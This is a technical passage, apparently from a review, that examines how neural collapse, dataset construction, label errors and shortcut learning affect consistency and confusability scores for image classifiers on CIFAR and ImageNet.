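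Long training doesn't always lead to full neural collapse. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, trained networks until their loss was almost zero, but for some combinations of network and dataset, such as VGG on CIFAR-10, the spread of the training features didn't become negligible. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) found no strong sign of collapse on two image and two text datasets with networks trained in the usual way, even after more than three times the usual number of steps.

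### Training images and test images

Whether collapse extends to test images depends partly on how collapse is defined. In AIhub's *investigating neural collapse in deep classification networks* (2022), the researchers who first described collapse say they also observe it on test data, but much more slowly. Hui and colleagues found that test features did not collapse in any of the settings they tried. In ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, for example, the spread of the training features seemed to be heading for zero, while the spread of the test features levelled off well above zero.

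They use the word "collapse" only if test images converge to single points as training goes on, however small the training set. A decrease in spread is not enough. They distinguish a weak version, in which each test image converges to any one of the class points, from a strong version, in which it converges to the correct one. The strong version is unachievable in practice, because even a network trained on ten photographs would have to classify every future photograph as well as the best possible classifier could. The weak version is possible in principle, but they didn't observe it.

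The two spreads can move in opposite directions. When Hui and colleagues increased the CIFAR-10 training set from 12,500 to 50,000 images, the test features became tighter and the training features looser. A study that compares consistency only on training images could so rank these networks in the wrong order. The team expects the training spread to vanish at every size with enough training, so part of this effect comes from ending training before that point.

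Sakamoto and Sato prove a limit on how much the spread of a class can differ between training images and all possible images. The limit shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of training images per class, but it also contains factors that grow with the network's weights. With random labels, the actual difference is large even with 5,000 images per class, so the limit must also be large and can't guarantee that the two spreads are close.

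For networks that haven't collapsed, the choice of images may matter less. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, the spread on training images was within a factor of ten of the spread on held-out images for all four datasets. But a tenfold difference can still change consistency a lot, which falls from 0.98 to 0.83 if $r^2$ rises from 0.02 to 0.2. It would be best to report both scores for both sets of images.

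### Correlations between units

Even when a class has almost collapsed, its features still vary slightly around their mean, but this variation barely affects cosine similarity. In *Topological Neural Collapse*, Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto (2026) looked for structure in the variation and found that the structure became less stable as the features collapsed.

The MLPs had six hidden layers of 4,096 units and were trained on four image datasets. For each class and layer, a graph connects every pair of units. Each connection's strength is the size of the correlation between the two units' activations over the images of that class. Correlation adjusts for each unit's average and spread, so shrinking all the variation by the same factor would leave the graph unchanged.

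To compare two graphs, they kept only the strongest connections in each that link all the units without forming a loop. They sorted these by strength and averaged the squared differences between the two lists. This comparison ignores which units are connected, so two graphs can count as identical even if their strong connections join different units.

A graph describes a group of images, so it can't be used to measure the similarity between two individual images. The researchers used split-half variability instead. They divided each class's training images into two random halves, made a graph from each half, and measured the difference between the two graphs. If the correlations are a stable property of the class, the graphs should be similar.

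On CIFAR-10, the usual measure of spread in the last hidden layer fell from 21.3 before training to 0.034 at the end, while split-half variability rose about 61-fold. At first, two halves of one class differed only 3% as much as halves of two different classes, but by the end they differed 63% as much. Split-half variability also rose 14-fold on CIFAR-100 and 242-fold on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures.

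Inactive units complicate this result. Some units output zero for every image of a class, which leaves their correlations undefined, and the researchers set those correlations to zero. In the last hidden layer on CIFAR-10, the share of inactive units per class rose from 14% before training to 24% at the end. About half the layer's units were inactive for some classes and active for others. A possible theoretical reason is that when class means are perpendicular and have no negative entries, each channel can be active for only one class.

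These units mainly exaggerated the differences between classes. When Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto kept only units that were inactive for fewer than 20% of the classes, the distance between CIFAR-10 classes ended near its initial value instead of more than doubling. Split-half variability still rose 47-fold. But the correction doesn't remove units that are almost inactive. Two units that respond only to the same image out of thousands are almost perfectly correlated in the half that contains it and inactive in the other. A growing number of such units could raise the variability without any deeper change in how the network handles the class.

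The CIFAR-100 result is weaker. Only 161 of the 4,096 units remained after the correction, and the rank correlation between collapse and variability was only −0.21, compared with −0.82 on CIFAR-10. Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto caution that they used one random split per training run, a single loss function and only ReLU networks, and that they can't say whether collapse causes the change. Repeating the measurement with an activation function that never outputs exact zeros would remove the inactive units.

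## CIFAR-10 with merged labels and ImageNet with newly collected images

A network trained on random labels can represent a class consistently even if the pictures in it have nothing in common. The scores also depend on less drastic choices by a dataset's makers, such as which classes to list and which pictures to collect for each. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, gave pairs of CIFAR-10 classes a common label. Shirali and Hardt (2024), in *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, kept ImageNet's class names and collected new pictures for them.

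### Five labels for ten kinds of picture

Yang and colleagues merged airplanes with dogs, automobiles with frogs, birds with horses, cats with ships, and deer with trucks. They paired the classes by number, without regard to meaning. They then trained a ResNet-18 on the five new labels for about 350 passes through the data, continuing well after it had stopped making mistakes on the training images. By the usual measures of neural collapse, the features just before the output layer had gathered into five tight, evenly spaced groups.

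They didn't calculate intra-class consistency, but it should be close to 1 on the training images when the network is trained on the merged labels. It would be much lower for the same images if the labels were merged only after training. The activation scores that Deng and colleagues report for their CIFAR-10 ResNet imply an average similarity of about 0.48 between images from two neighbouring classes (a consistency of 0.894 times a confusability of 0.542). Half the pairs in a merged class would be of this kind, so its consistency would be about 0.69, and lower still if the two classes weren't neighbours.

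To find out whether the network still separated cats from ships, Yang and colleagues calculated the average squared distance between the features of every two original classes, including each class and itself:

$$D_{ij} = \frac{1}{n_i n_j}\sum_{u,v}\big\lVert h^{(i)}_u - h^{(j)}_v\big\rVert^2$$

Here $h^{(i)}_u$ is the feature vector of image $u$ in original class $i$, and $n_i$ is the number of images in that class. The result is a ten-by-ten grid in which darker cells mean smaller distances. If only the labels mattered, a cat would be as close to a ship as to another cat, and the grid would have three equally dark diagonal lines, a central one comparing each class with itself and two outer ones comparing merged partners. If only image content mattered, just the central line would be dark.

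The actual grid was in between. The central line appeared first, so the network grouped the pictures by their original class before it pulled the merged partners together. All three lines were dark by the end, but the central one was clearly darker, and the difference was still there after 1,000 passes.

### Recovering the original labels

Yang and colleagues then tried to recover the ten classes without using the original labels. For each merged class, they used t-SNE, a method that keeps close neighbours together, to place the training images on a plane, then split them into two groups with a standard clustering program. They trained a linear classifier on the network's features to predict which of the ten resulting groups an image belonged to, and tested it on the ordinary CIFAR-10 test images. Because the groups have no names, they tried every way of matching them to the original classes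 and reported the best result.

The accuracy was over 93%, about the same as for a ResNet-18 trained on all ten labels from the start. A classifier that could identify only the merged label would pick the correct one of its two classes about half the time.

The groups were real, since arbitrary halves of a merged class would not match cats and ships in new pictures. The groups also came from the training images, whose features had collapsed. The team knew there were two subgroups in each class, an advantage that someone looking for unknown subgroups would lack.

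### How a small spread can separate subclasses

A simple model shows how consistency can be close to 1 in a class that splits so cleanly. Let the mean of the cat-and-ship class have length 1. The cats' mean is a distance $d$ to one side of it and the ships' mean the same distance to the other, in a direction perpendicular to the class mean. Individual images scatter around their own subclass mean at a typical distance $s$, in many unrelated directions. Then

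$$S_{\text{intra}} \approx \frac{1}{1+d^2+s^2}, \qquad \frac{D_{\text{cat, ship}}}{D_{\text{cat, cat}}} = \frac{4d^2+2s^2}{2s^2} = 1 + \frac{2d^2}{s^2}$$

Yang and colleagues use a ratio of this kind to measure subclass structure in artificial data, and a value near 1 means there is none.

| Offset of each subclass, $d$ | Scatter within a subclass, $s$ | Consistency | Distance ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
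| 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.999 | 19 |
| 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.99999 | 19 |
| 0 | 0.032 | 0.999 | 1 |

Consistency depends only on the total spread, whereas the ratio depends on how much of that spread lies between the subclasses. Shrinking all of the spread tenfold moves consistency even closer to 1 but leaves the subclasses as easy to separate as before. A linear classifier can separate them by putting large weights on the small difference between them, whereas cosine similarity has no weights to adjust.

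As with random labels, a consistency near 1 correctly describes the output layer, which may treat cats and ships almost exactly alike. But Deng and colleagues also take similar patterns to mean that images of a class follow similar decision pathways. The merged classes are a counterexample, because a network is unlikely to recognise cats and ships by the same features. The remaining gap probably arises because earlier layers process them separately.

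Yang and colleagues prove that such a gap can arise in a simple network with one hidden layer. The data are four clouds of random points, two with one label and two with another. Under certain conditions on the size of the network and the data, two points from the same cloud end up much closer together than two points from different clouds with the same label. This happens because the hidden units respond more to the centre of a cloud than to the random variation of its points.

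### Bicycles, motorcycles and the VGG exception

Arbitrary pairs such as cats and ships are an easy case. CIFAR-100 groups its 100 classes more naturally, into 20 broad categories of five. Yang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on the 20 categories and plotted the features within each one. Bicycles and motorcycles were mixed together, but apart from buses, pickup trucks and trains. Crabs and lobsters were also mixed, and the other three invertebrates in their category stood further apart. When the team instead merged the 100 classes into 20 random groups, the classes within each group separated much better.

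The comparison relies on looking at plots, but it suggests that clustering is best at finding hidden subgroups when they look very different from each other. A person browsing the pictures would probably notice those subgroups anyway.

The effect also depends on the network. DenseNet-121, another convolutional design, behaved like the ResNet. In VGG-18, however, the three dark lines appeared at almost the same time and were about equally dark, so its features barely distinguished the merged partners at any stage. Yang and colleagues don't know why. They also found that the learning rate and the penalty on large weights affected how strong the structure was in the ResNet. Two networks can therefore both have a consistency close to 1 on the same merged class even if only one still separates its subclasses.

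### ImageNet rebuilt from captions

ImageNet's makers searched the web for pictures of each class and asked crowd workers to confirm that each picture showed the object. Shirali and Hardt wanted to know what the dataset would look like if its makers had chosen pictures by their captions alone. They used LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million web pictures with their accompanying text.

Shirali and Hardt used two tests to select pictures for their new dataset, LAIONet. First, a picture's caption had to contain one of the names of an ImageNet class, which left 21 million pictures. Second, the caption had to be close in meaning to the name and definition of the class, as measured by CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions. The second test removes, for example, pictures of sportswear with "puma" in the caption, which pass the first test because "puma" is also a name for the class "cougar".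 After Shirali and Hardt removed some further pictures, including those that matched several classes, 822,000 pictures in 915 of the 1,000 classes remained.

They measured how varied each class was by the average cosine similarity between pairs of its pictures. This is the formula for intra-class consistency, with CLIP's embedding of each picture in place of a classifier's channels. In almost two-thirds of the classes, similarity was significantly lower in LAIONet than in ImageNet. They used the same CLIP model for both datasets, so the lower scores came from differences in the pictures.

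Classifiers trained on ImageNet were 5 to 12 percentage points less accurate on LAIONet, with every class counted equally. They tended to do worst in the classes where similarity had fallen most. Wrong captions could lower both similarity and accuracy by putting pictures of the wrong thing in a class. But CLIP's accuracy differed by only about 2 points between the datasets, which suggests that the pictures generally show the right objects. Shirali and Hardt acknowledge that this evidence is weaker because CLIP had also helped to choose the pictures. They repeated the selection with a different text model, MPNet, and found lower similarity in more than 70% of the classes.

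They attribute this to ImageNet's crowd workers, who saw the pictures and favoured typical ones. This can be checked directly with ImageNetV2, a later test set made by nearly the same procedure. In its three versions, an average of 73%, 85% and 93% of workers accepted each picture. The version with the least agreement was the most varied and the most like LAIONet, and similarity was higher in the version with the most agreement. A dataset's makers can therefore raise the average similarity within a class just by being stricter about which pictures they accept.

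Shirali and Hardt also took the original captions, which are available for about a third of ImageNet pictures, and found the LAION picture with the closest caption to each. The LAION pictures were significantly more varied in almost 70% of the classes, even though the captions were similar.

The high consistency that Deng and colleagues report for ImageNet may therefore partly reflect how typical ImageNet's pictures are. CLIP's similarities can't show how much, because a classifier trained on class labels discards more of the variation within a class than CLIP does. Calculating the scores for one trained ResNet on both ImageNet and LAIONet would show this without new training.

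Some classes are uniform simply because many of their pictures show the same object. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024), in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*, found that 34 of the 50 validation pictures of planetariums show the same building in Buenos Aires, so 561 of the 1,225 pairs in the class (46%) compare that building with itself. Training and validation pictures can also show different kinds of object. The training pictures for "canoe" are mainly of canoes, but the validation pictures are all of kayaks. Decision pattern shift could be large for this class just because the boats are different.

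### Laptops, notebooks and tuskers

Inter-class confusability also depends on the dataset's list of class names. ImageNet took its classes from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning, and some of these classes overlap. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) pointed out that certain classes divide essentially identical groups of images. Kisel and colleagues later searched systematically for such problems and found 151 problematic classes in 48 groups.

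Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, had to settle these cases when they relabelled all 50,000 validation images:

| Relation between the classes | Example | Rule for the new labels |
|---|---|---|
| Near-synonyms | "laptop" and "notebook" | Use one of the two consistently |
| One class inside another | "bathtub" and "tub" | Use the more specific class |
| Part and whole | "space bar" and "computer keyboard" | Label both |

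Near-synonyms should have a confusability close to 1, at least for activation patterns on new images, because their pictures are interchangeable. Kisel and colleagues found that OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, classified 36% of the training pictures labelled "laptop" as laptops and 45% as notebooks. WordNet defines a "sunglass" as a lens for starting fires with sunlight, but the collectors filled both the "sunglass" and "sunglasses" classes with pictures of sunglasses.

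For such pairs, low confusability would be worrying because it could mean that the network has learned a quirk of the dataset, although Deng and colleagues treat lower confusability as better throughout. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024) notes that more accurate models exploit labelling biases to pick the "correct" one of two equivalent classes. A network could learn, for example, that one search term tended to return older machines.

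Yang and colleagues split each CIFAR-10 class at random into two and trained a ResNet-18 on the resulting 20 labels, which resembles an extreme case of two names for one thing. The features first moved towards ten groups, one for each original class. By the end of training, the two halves of each class had moved apart but were still closer to each other than to other classes. Training can therefore lower the similarity between two classes that have no real difference.

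Overlap between classes isn't always mutual. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* discusses "tusker", which WordNet defines as an animal with tusks. Every African elephant is therefore a tusker, but a tusker could also be a boar. The study accepts the answer "tusker" for a picture labelled "African elephant", but not the reverse. The cosine between two class means is the same in both directions, so it can't distinguish a class contained in another from a pair of synonyms.

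A modest number of overlapping classes can noticeably raise the average confusability. If 849 classes had a confusability of 0.30 and the 151 problematic ones had 0.90, the average would be 0.39. A small selection of classes would hide most of this increase. Deng and colleagues may have calculated their ImageNet scores on only 50 classes. If a random selection of that size includes "laptop", for example, there is only a 5% chance that it also includes that class's one near-synonym. The missing near-synonyms lower confusability beyond the effect of having fewer classes.

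When measuring accuracy, Volkov and colleagues keep a list of equivalent classes and accept either name as correct, as do Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*. The same list could provide a simple correction for confusability, by skipping a class's listed equivalents when looking for its nearest neighbour. Reporting the skipped similarities separately would still show whether the network distinguishes the equivalents.

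### Wrong and missing labels

Volkov and colleagues found that about 12% of the original validation labels are wrong, including those of the 3.8% of images that show no ImageNet class. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) uses their new labels but also accepts equivalent class names, and reports that 11.1% of the original labels are wrong. Both estimates are much better than earlier ones based on part of the dataset, but the seven annotators were not wildlife experts, so some of their animal labels may still be wrong.

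An error rate of 12% seems hard to reconcile with the scores. Deng and colleagues report a decision-pattern consistency of 0.960 for a ResNet on ImageNet. By the earlier formula for a perpendicular subgroup, this means at most about 2% of a class can point in a completely different direction. If 12% did, consistency would be 0.79.

Several explanations are possible. The new labels cover only the validation set, and the training labels or the 50 selected classes may have fewer errors. A network can also learn to give a mislabelled training image the same features as other images with the same label, as the random-label experiments show. Finally, many wrong labels are nearly right, such as "polecat" for a domestic ferret, and the network may use much the same channels for these images as for correctly labelled ones.

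Consistency can be high in a class where nearly every label is wrong. With an expert's help, Kisel and colleagues found that only one of the 50 validation pictures labelled "black-footed ferret" shows that species, while 80% show domestic ferrets. A network that handled all the domestic ferrets alike would give the class a high consistency score, but that score would mostly reflect how the network handles domestic ferrets.

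Pictures that fit several labels are more common than wrong labels. Volkov and colleagues found objects from more than one ImageNet class in 33.3% of the validation images. A photograph of a desk with a computer on it could belong to "desk", "monitor" or "computer keyboard", and the original label often depends on the search term used to find it. Such classes have similar activation means because their pictures show the same scenes. Their decision patterns can still be far apart because of the class weights.

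### Broad and narrow categories

Even without errors or synonyms in the labels, the makers of a dataset must decide how narrow its classes should be. By design, every CIFAR-100 class has four closely related classes. This may partly explain why Deng and colleagues' ResNets have a higher decision-pattern confusability on CIFAR-100 (0.548) than on ImageNet (0.307), particularly if the ImageNet score covers only 50 classes.

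The effect of related classes also changes during training. In *Hypernym Bias*, Malashin, Yachnaya and Mullin (2025) divided ImageNet's classes into animals, artifacts and everything else, and tracked how soon a ResNet-50 could tell the three groups apart. It reached 95% of its best accuracy on this split after 6 passes through the training data, compared with 64 passes for three random groups of the same sizes.

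They also compared the distances between classes in the network's features with the distances between the class names in WordNet. In the top layers, the correlation rose quickly during the first five passes, peaked at 0.6 in the middle of training and then declined. Their distances come from a transformed version of the features, so the result doesn't translate directly into cosines between class means. But it suggests that related classes, such as two breeds of dog, become less similar late in training. If so, a network stopped early would have higher confusability than one trained to the end on the same pictures with the same class list.

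## ImageNet classes with several decision strategies

The two scores reduce each class to one average. In *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*, Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2023) instead fit several clusters to each class, using vectors much like decision patterns. They call the method prototypical concept-based explanations and interpret each cluster as a strategy that the network uses to recognise the class.

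### Relevance scores and clusters

The vectors contain one relevance score per channel, which Dreyer and colleagues compute with layer-wise relevance propagation. They start from the logit of a class and divide it among the units of the layer below, in proportion to what each contributed. They repeat this backwards to the layer they want to study, then add up each channel's shares over all positions. In ReLU networks, the version they prefer gives nearly the same result as multiplying every activation by its gradient and adding up the products.

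For the last maps of a ResNet, those products add up to the decision pattern times a constant. Dreyer and colleagues then divide each vector by the sum of the absolute values of its entries to express the scores as percentages. The cat pattern (4, 3, 0) from the earlier example becomes 57%, 43% and 0%. The truck pattern (−2, 0, 3) of the same image becomes −40%, 0% and 60%.

Next, they fit a Gaussian mixture to the vectors of each class. A Gaussian is a bell curve, and in many dimensions it forms a cloud that is densest at its centre and can be wider in some directions than in others. A mixture adds several clouds together:

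$$q_c(\nu) = \sum_i \lambda_i\,\mathcal{N}(\nu;\,\mu_i,\Sigma_i)$$

Here $\nu$ is an image's relevance vector, $\mu_i$ is the centre of cloud $i$, $\Sigma_i$ describes the cloud's shape, and $\lambda_i$ is its share of the class. The researchers choose the number of clouds and take the starting centres from a simpler clustering program. Fitting then adjusts the centres, shapes and shares to make the training images as probable as possible. Each centre is a prototype, which the researchers illustrate with the training image closest to it.

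For a new image, the mixture gives a density, which is low if the network's evidence is unusual for the class. It also identifies the most likely prototype. Subtracting that prototype from the image's vector shows which channels contributed more or less than usual. In one flamingo image, a channel for water contributed more than in the prototype and a channel for red contributed less.

### Bramblings and robins

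With one cloud per class, the prototype is the average relevance vector, so the cosine between two prototypes is almost the same quantity that inter-class confusability is based on. Dreyer and colleagues calculated this cosine for the first 20 ImageNet classes in the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16. The fish prototypes resembled one another, as did the bird prototypes. Among the birds, the brambling and robin prototypes had a similarity of 80%.

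This is about twice the average confusability that Deng and colleagues report for VGG16 on ImageNet. The two studies scale their vectors differently, but the comparison shows how far a single class can be from the average.

The difference between the two prototypes is more informative than the cosine. A channel for orange-brown colour supports both the brambling and the robin. A channel for a spotted grey and white texture is more important for the brambling, and one for patches of brown, white and black is more important for the robin. The hen and the cock share an eye channel, but red matters more for the cock. People name the channels by looking at the training images in which each channel was most relevant and deciding what those images have in common.

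### Inside "carton" and "tiger cat"

For the ImageNet class "carton", the most characteristic channel of the single prototype responds to a grey Chinese watermark across the whole picture. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) reports that earlier researchers found the same shortcut in a VGG16 by clustering heat maps. Many carton pictures also have a web address or date in the bottom right corner, but the network is unlikely to have learned to use these, because the usual preprocessing crops out that corner.

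Dreyer and colleagues also found a group of pictures of cartons with cats sitting in them. With one prototype for the class, these pictures are outliers. The network still gives them a high probability of being cartons, partly because of cat channels, according to the relevance scores. With eight prototypes, one of the prototypes represents these pictures.

The channels are sometimes hard to name. One channel that is relevant to several carton prototypes responds to thin lines and seems mainly to detect spider webs. The researchers think either the printing on the boxes or the watermark activates it.

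In the class "tiger cat", which is meant for striped domestic cats, some prototypes of a ResNet-18 show tigers. These tigers were mislabelled in the training data, probably because the names are similar. They also affect how the method describes correctly labelled pictures. For example, the network correctly classified an orange cat asleep on a blanket, but the closest of six prototypes was a tiger because both images shared a channel for stripes.

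A separate prototype can be harmless. The hens divide into brown, white and black, and the polar bears into those on ice, in water and in front of a grey background. The training procedure can also create a group. For "pickelhaube", a spiked German helmet, one prototype consists of soldiers whose heads are outside the frame. Random cropping during training had removed the helmets, and the network relied on the uniforms instead.

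### Relevance compared with activations

Dreyer and colleagues tested whether prototypes can separate known groups, using eight related animal classes at a time, such as eight kinds of cat. They computed eight prototypes from half of the training images and matched the other half to them. Coverage is the percentage of images matched to the right class, and guessing would give 12.5%. For outlier detection, they added images from five other classes of the same family and measured how well the density separated these from images of the original eight classes. Guessing would give 50 on this test.

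A third measure, stability, is the cosine similarity between matching prototypes from different subsets of the data, multiplied here by 100. The team fitted five prototypes to each of ten subsets. All values are averages over several layers.

| Measure | Vectors | VGG-16 | ResNet-18 | EfficientNet-B0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Relevance | 56.4 | 66.5 | 71.3 |
| Coverage | Activation | 24.8 | 41.6 | 36.1 |
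| Outlier detection | Relevance | 70.9 | 78.8 | 82.8 |
| Outlier detection | Activation | 55.8 | 60.8 | 60.2 |
| Stability | Relevance | 91.7 | 90.6 | 96.1 |
| Stability | Activation | 98.7 | 98.8 | 92.8 |

Relevance is clearly better on the first two measures. If the team calculated each image's relevance for its own class, some of this advantage could come from the label, as with decision patterns. Activations have more stable prototypes in two of the three networks, but that is weak evidence in their favour, because vectors without negative entries tend to have high cosines.

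Adding prototypes improves coverage and outlier detection, and each prototype depends on fewer channels, which makes it easier to interpret. But the prototypes also become less stable, so a different sample of the same pictures is more likely to give different ones.

### Shortcuts in part of a class and in all of it

The carton class shows two ways a shortcut can fail to show up in the scores. The cats affect only part of the class. If they appear in only one image in twenty, the proportion used in the earlier constructed class, consistency stays high. *UNBOX* (2026), which describes a classifier's behaviour in words using only its outputs, allows for this problem. It searches for the features that define a class as a whole, but also describes individual images because the search may average out misleading cues.

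A shortcut that covers the whole class has the opposite effect, because it gives the images something in common. Suppose that images of class A have an average similarity of 0.6, and that A's mean has a similarity of 0.5 to that of its nearest neighbour, B, which is equally scattered. Now put a watermark on every A image, and let it contribute the same amount to A's logit each time, through a channel that neither class used before. If that amount is $t$ times the length of the rest of the pattern, the consistency of a large class becomes

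$$S_{\text{intra}} = \frac{0.6 + t^2}{1 + t^2}$$

| Watermark's contribution, $t$ | Consistency of A | Similarity to B, watermark only in A | Similarity to B, watermark in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.31 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.18 | 0.93 |

When only A has the watermark, both scores improve as the network relies on it more. At $t = 2$, the class meets both thresholds that Deng and colleagues use. If the watermark also supports B, it makes the two classes more similar, and the problem could then show up as high confusability.

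Watermarks affect more than one class. *Mark My Words* (2023) tested 20 ImageNet networks by checking whether each class's logit could distinguish watermarked pictures from unwatermarked ones. In GoogLeNet, as many as 285 of the 1,000 classes were sensitive to Chinese watermarks.

Measuring an image's distance from the class average doesn't reveal a shortcut that is part of that average. Many training pictures of the class "Windsor tie" are blurred, and Dreyer and colleagues found that a VGG-16 had a channel for blur that supported the class. The network classified an unrelated blurred photograph as "Windsor tie", and the outlier test did not flag it because the evidence for that classification closely resembled a prototype for ties.

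The table is idealised, because real shortcuts rarely appear in every picture or provide all the evidence. *Navigate Beyond Shortcuts* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) studied datasets in which most but not all images of a class share a misleading attribute. Early in training, the networks learned the shortcut and formed a biased feature space that had not collapsed and was hard to reverse. A shortcut may therefore raise consistency less than the formula suggests. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) found many decisions that relied on both relevant features and misleading ones, such as the water around a ship. VGG relied on misleading features most often.

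### Digits that change colour

Colored MNIST is a standard way to create a shortcut that covers a whole class. In the version that *Null-sampling for Interpretable and Fair Representations* (2020) describes, each digit has its own average colour in the training set. The experimenters control how reliably colour predicts the digit by changing how much the colours vary around these averages. In the test set, each picture gets one of the ten colours at random.

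Deng and colleagues measured the shifts on randomly coloured digits and found one peak near zero and several further away. Their explanation is that the network learned a separate decision pattern for each colour, so randomly coloured digits activate different patterns.

For example, suppose a network has three channels, which respond only to colour, and every zero in the training set is red. The output weights for "0" are (2, 1, −1).

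| Colour of the zero | Activations | Pattern for "0" | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red, as in training | (2, 1, 0) | (4, 1, 0) | 0 |
| Orange | (1, 2, 0) | (2, 2, 0) | 0.14 |
| Blue | (0, 0, 2) | (0, 0, −2) | 1 |

The training zeros have a consistency of 1, although the network has learned nothing about their shape. In the test set, each colour produces its own peak, and the peaks for colours that share channels with red are closer to zero. With ten equally likely colours, about a tenth of the test digits keep their training colour by chance, so the peak near zero is not evidence that the network recognises any digits by shape.

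Randomising the colours exposes the shortcut, but the experimenters first have to know that colour is the problem. On new digits with the same colours as in training, the shifts would stay near zero.

Ordinary validation accuracy has this weakness too. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, trained a ResNet-18 to judge whether a small square was dark or bright, using pictures in which the brightness of the background matched the label 98% of the time. The network was right on 97.5% of validation pictures with the same bias, but on 51.1% of a balanced test set and 1.8% of the worst group, where the background was misleading. Exceptions that make up 2% of each class would barely lower the class's consistency score either.

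They also show a version of the coloured digits in which the shortcut covers only half a class. Half of the zeros are red, and all other digits are white. Clustering the network's heat maps for the zeros produces two distinct groups, one for zeros the network recognises by colour and one for those it recognises by shape. A split this even would be hard to miss in the consistency score, which would fall to 0.5 if the two halves were perpendicular.

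### Searching for unlabelled groups

Clustering was much less reliable when Delzer and Bender applied it to smaller groups and less obvious shortcuts. They used spectral relevance analysis, which links similar heat maps or channel relevances into a network and identifies tightly connected parts. Each dataset they constructed had 1,000 pictures, and the smallest groups had ten.

The method found the squares with unusual backgrounds almost perfectly. It did worse on photographs of faces, where a more opaque watermark usually went with a smile. Among the pictures of people who weren't smiling, it picked out 30 as having the opaque watermark, but only 20% of them did. When hair colour was the label and gender the shortcut, it found no usable groups, and the plots often grouped the portraits by background colour instead. In a set of tissue images from two hospitals, a black bar across a few pictures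 stood out more than the staining difference the researchers were looking for.

Standard clustering programs almost never gave usable groups, so the researchers had to draw the boundaries by hand on two-dimensional plots after trying many settings. They already knew what they were looking for. One type of plot also tended to break the largest group into several pieces, which someone without that knowledge could easily mistake for separate strategies.

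Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, trained a network to detect enlarged hearts in a much larger collection of 223,228 chest X-rays, and used a Gaussian mixture to divide the images into 15 groups. The network's accuracy ranged from 61% to 92% across these groups, compared with 80% to 95% across groups based on recorded information such as age, sex or other diagnoses.

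The clustering method partly explains the low accuracy of the worst group. It used the network's own predictions as well as a description of each image, and this group consists largely of images that the network had scored as positive. The network therefore detected 98% of the enlarged hearts in the group but correctly identified only 2% of the normal ones.

Another cluster, on which the network was 76% accurate, contained many patients with pacemakers. The team retrained the network to do better on its worst group, using membership of this cluster as the only group label. Balanced accuracy on pacemaker images rose from 70.0% to 73.2%. The improvement suggests that the cluster was useful, although only 200 test images had pacemaker labels.

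The image descriptions came from CLIP, not from the classifier. When the team switched to a version of CLIP trained on biomedical images, the differences in accuracy were similar but the clusters changed. Four of the 15 were associated with lung diseases, compared with none before. The clusters therefore partly reflect what CLIP can distinguish, which may not be what the classifier uses.

Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, build the search for groups into the classifier. Their tree-shaped network sends each image to an "easy" or a "hard" branch, depending on whether it classified the image correctly. These assignments serve as labels for the next round of training. On five test collections, the branches consistently isolated minority groups without using any group labels. The method depends on the network making mistakes on the minority,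 so it would probably miss a group that the network classifies correctly, like the cats in cartons.

### The number of clusters and what they represent

Dreyer and colleagues leave the automatic choice of the number of clusters to future work. Their pictures of fireboats show why this choice is difficult. A single prototype shows boats spraying a little water. Two prototypes separate boats that spray from boats that don't, and four also separate the spraying boats by the strength of the spray. That strength varies continuously, so the data may not contain four separate groups.

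Training images are also scarce. Fully describing one cloud's shape in 512 channels takes 131,328 numbers, but an ImageNet class has at most 1,300 training images, or about 160 for each of eight clouds. Dreyer and colleagues acknowledge that these estimates become unstable with few images.

*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) avoids choosing a number of strategies by mapping the images of a class, placing them close together if the same features were important to the network's answer. One map, of images classified as lemons, includes an orange that the network mistook for a lemon because of the texture of its peel. The reader still has to judge by eye where the boundaries between strategies are.

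Even a stable cluster need not be a separate mechanism. Brown hens and white hens could differ in one colour channel and share everything else. Dreyer and colleagues provide some indirect evidence on this. They switched off the channels most relevant to an image's nearest prototype and measured how far the logit fell. Using more prototypes helped when they removed only the top 10% of channels, but made no significant difference when they went on to remove all of them. The clusters may therefore differ mainly in a few strong channels.

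Changing the input shows more directly what a network relies on. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) did this for the ImageNet class "ox", using generated pictures of unwanted concepts. The "ox" logit separated these pictures from real photographs of oxen less well, especially when the pictures combined several concepts.

In *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) make small, realistic edits to an image until the classifier changes its answer. A person then judges whether the feature that matters has changed. If the answer goes from "blond" to "not blond" because the face looks more masculine while the hair stays blond, the network has been using gender as a shortcut. The method needs no group labels or clusters. It can also reveal a reliance on size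 or on the absence of a feature, which heat maps can miss.

Adding such pictures to the training data, with their correct labels, can also repair the network. When Delzer and Bender tried this on the squares, accuracy on the balanced test set rose from 51.1% to 94.5%. On one of the two versions of the tissue dataset, accuracy stayed at 75.4%. These experiments replaced the human judge with a second network trained on unbiased data, which may not exist in practice.

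Researchers could use a similar test to measure what the cats contribute to the carton class, by editing the cats out of the pictures or switching off the cat channels and seeing how far the carton logit falls. A large fall would confirm that the network uses the cats as evidence. It would not show whether the earlier layers process these cartons differently from the others, because the relevance vectors describe only one layer at a time.

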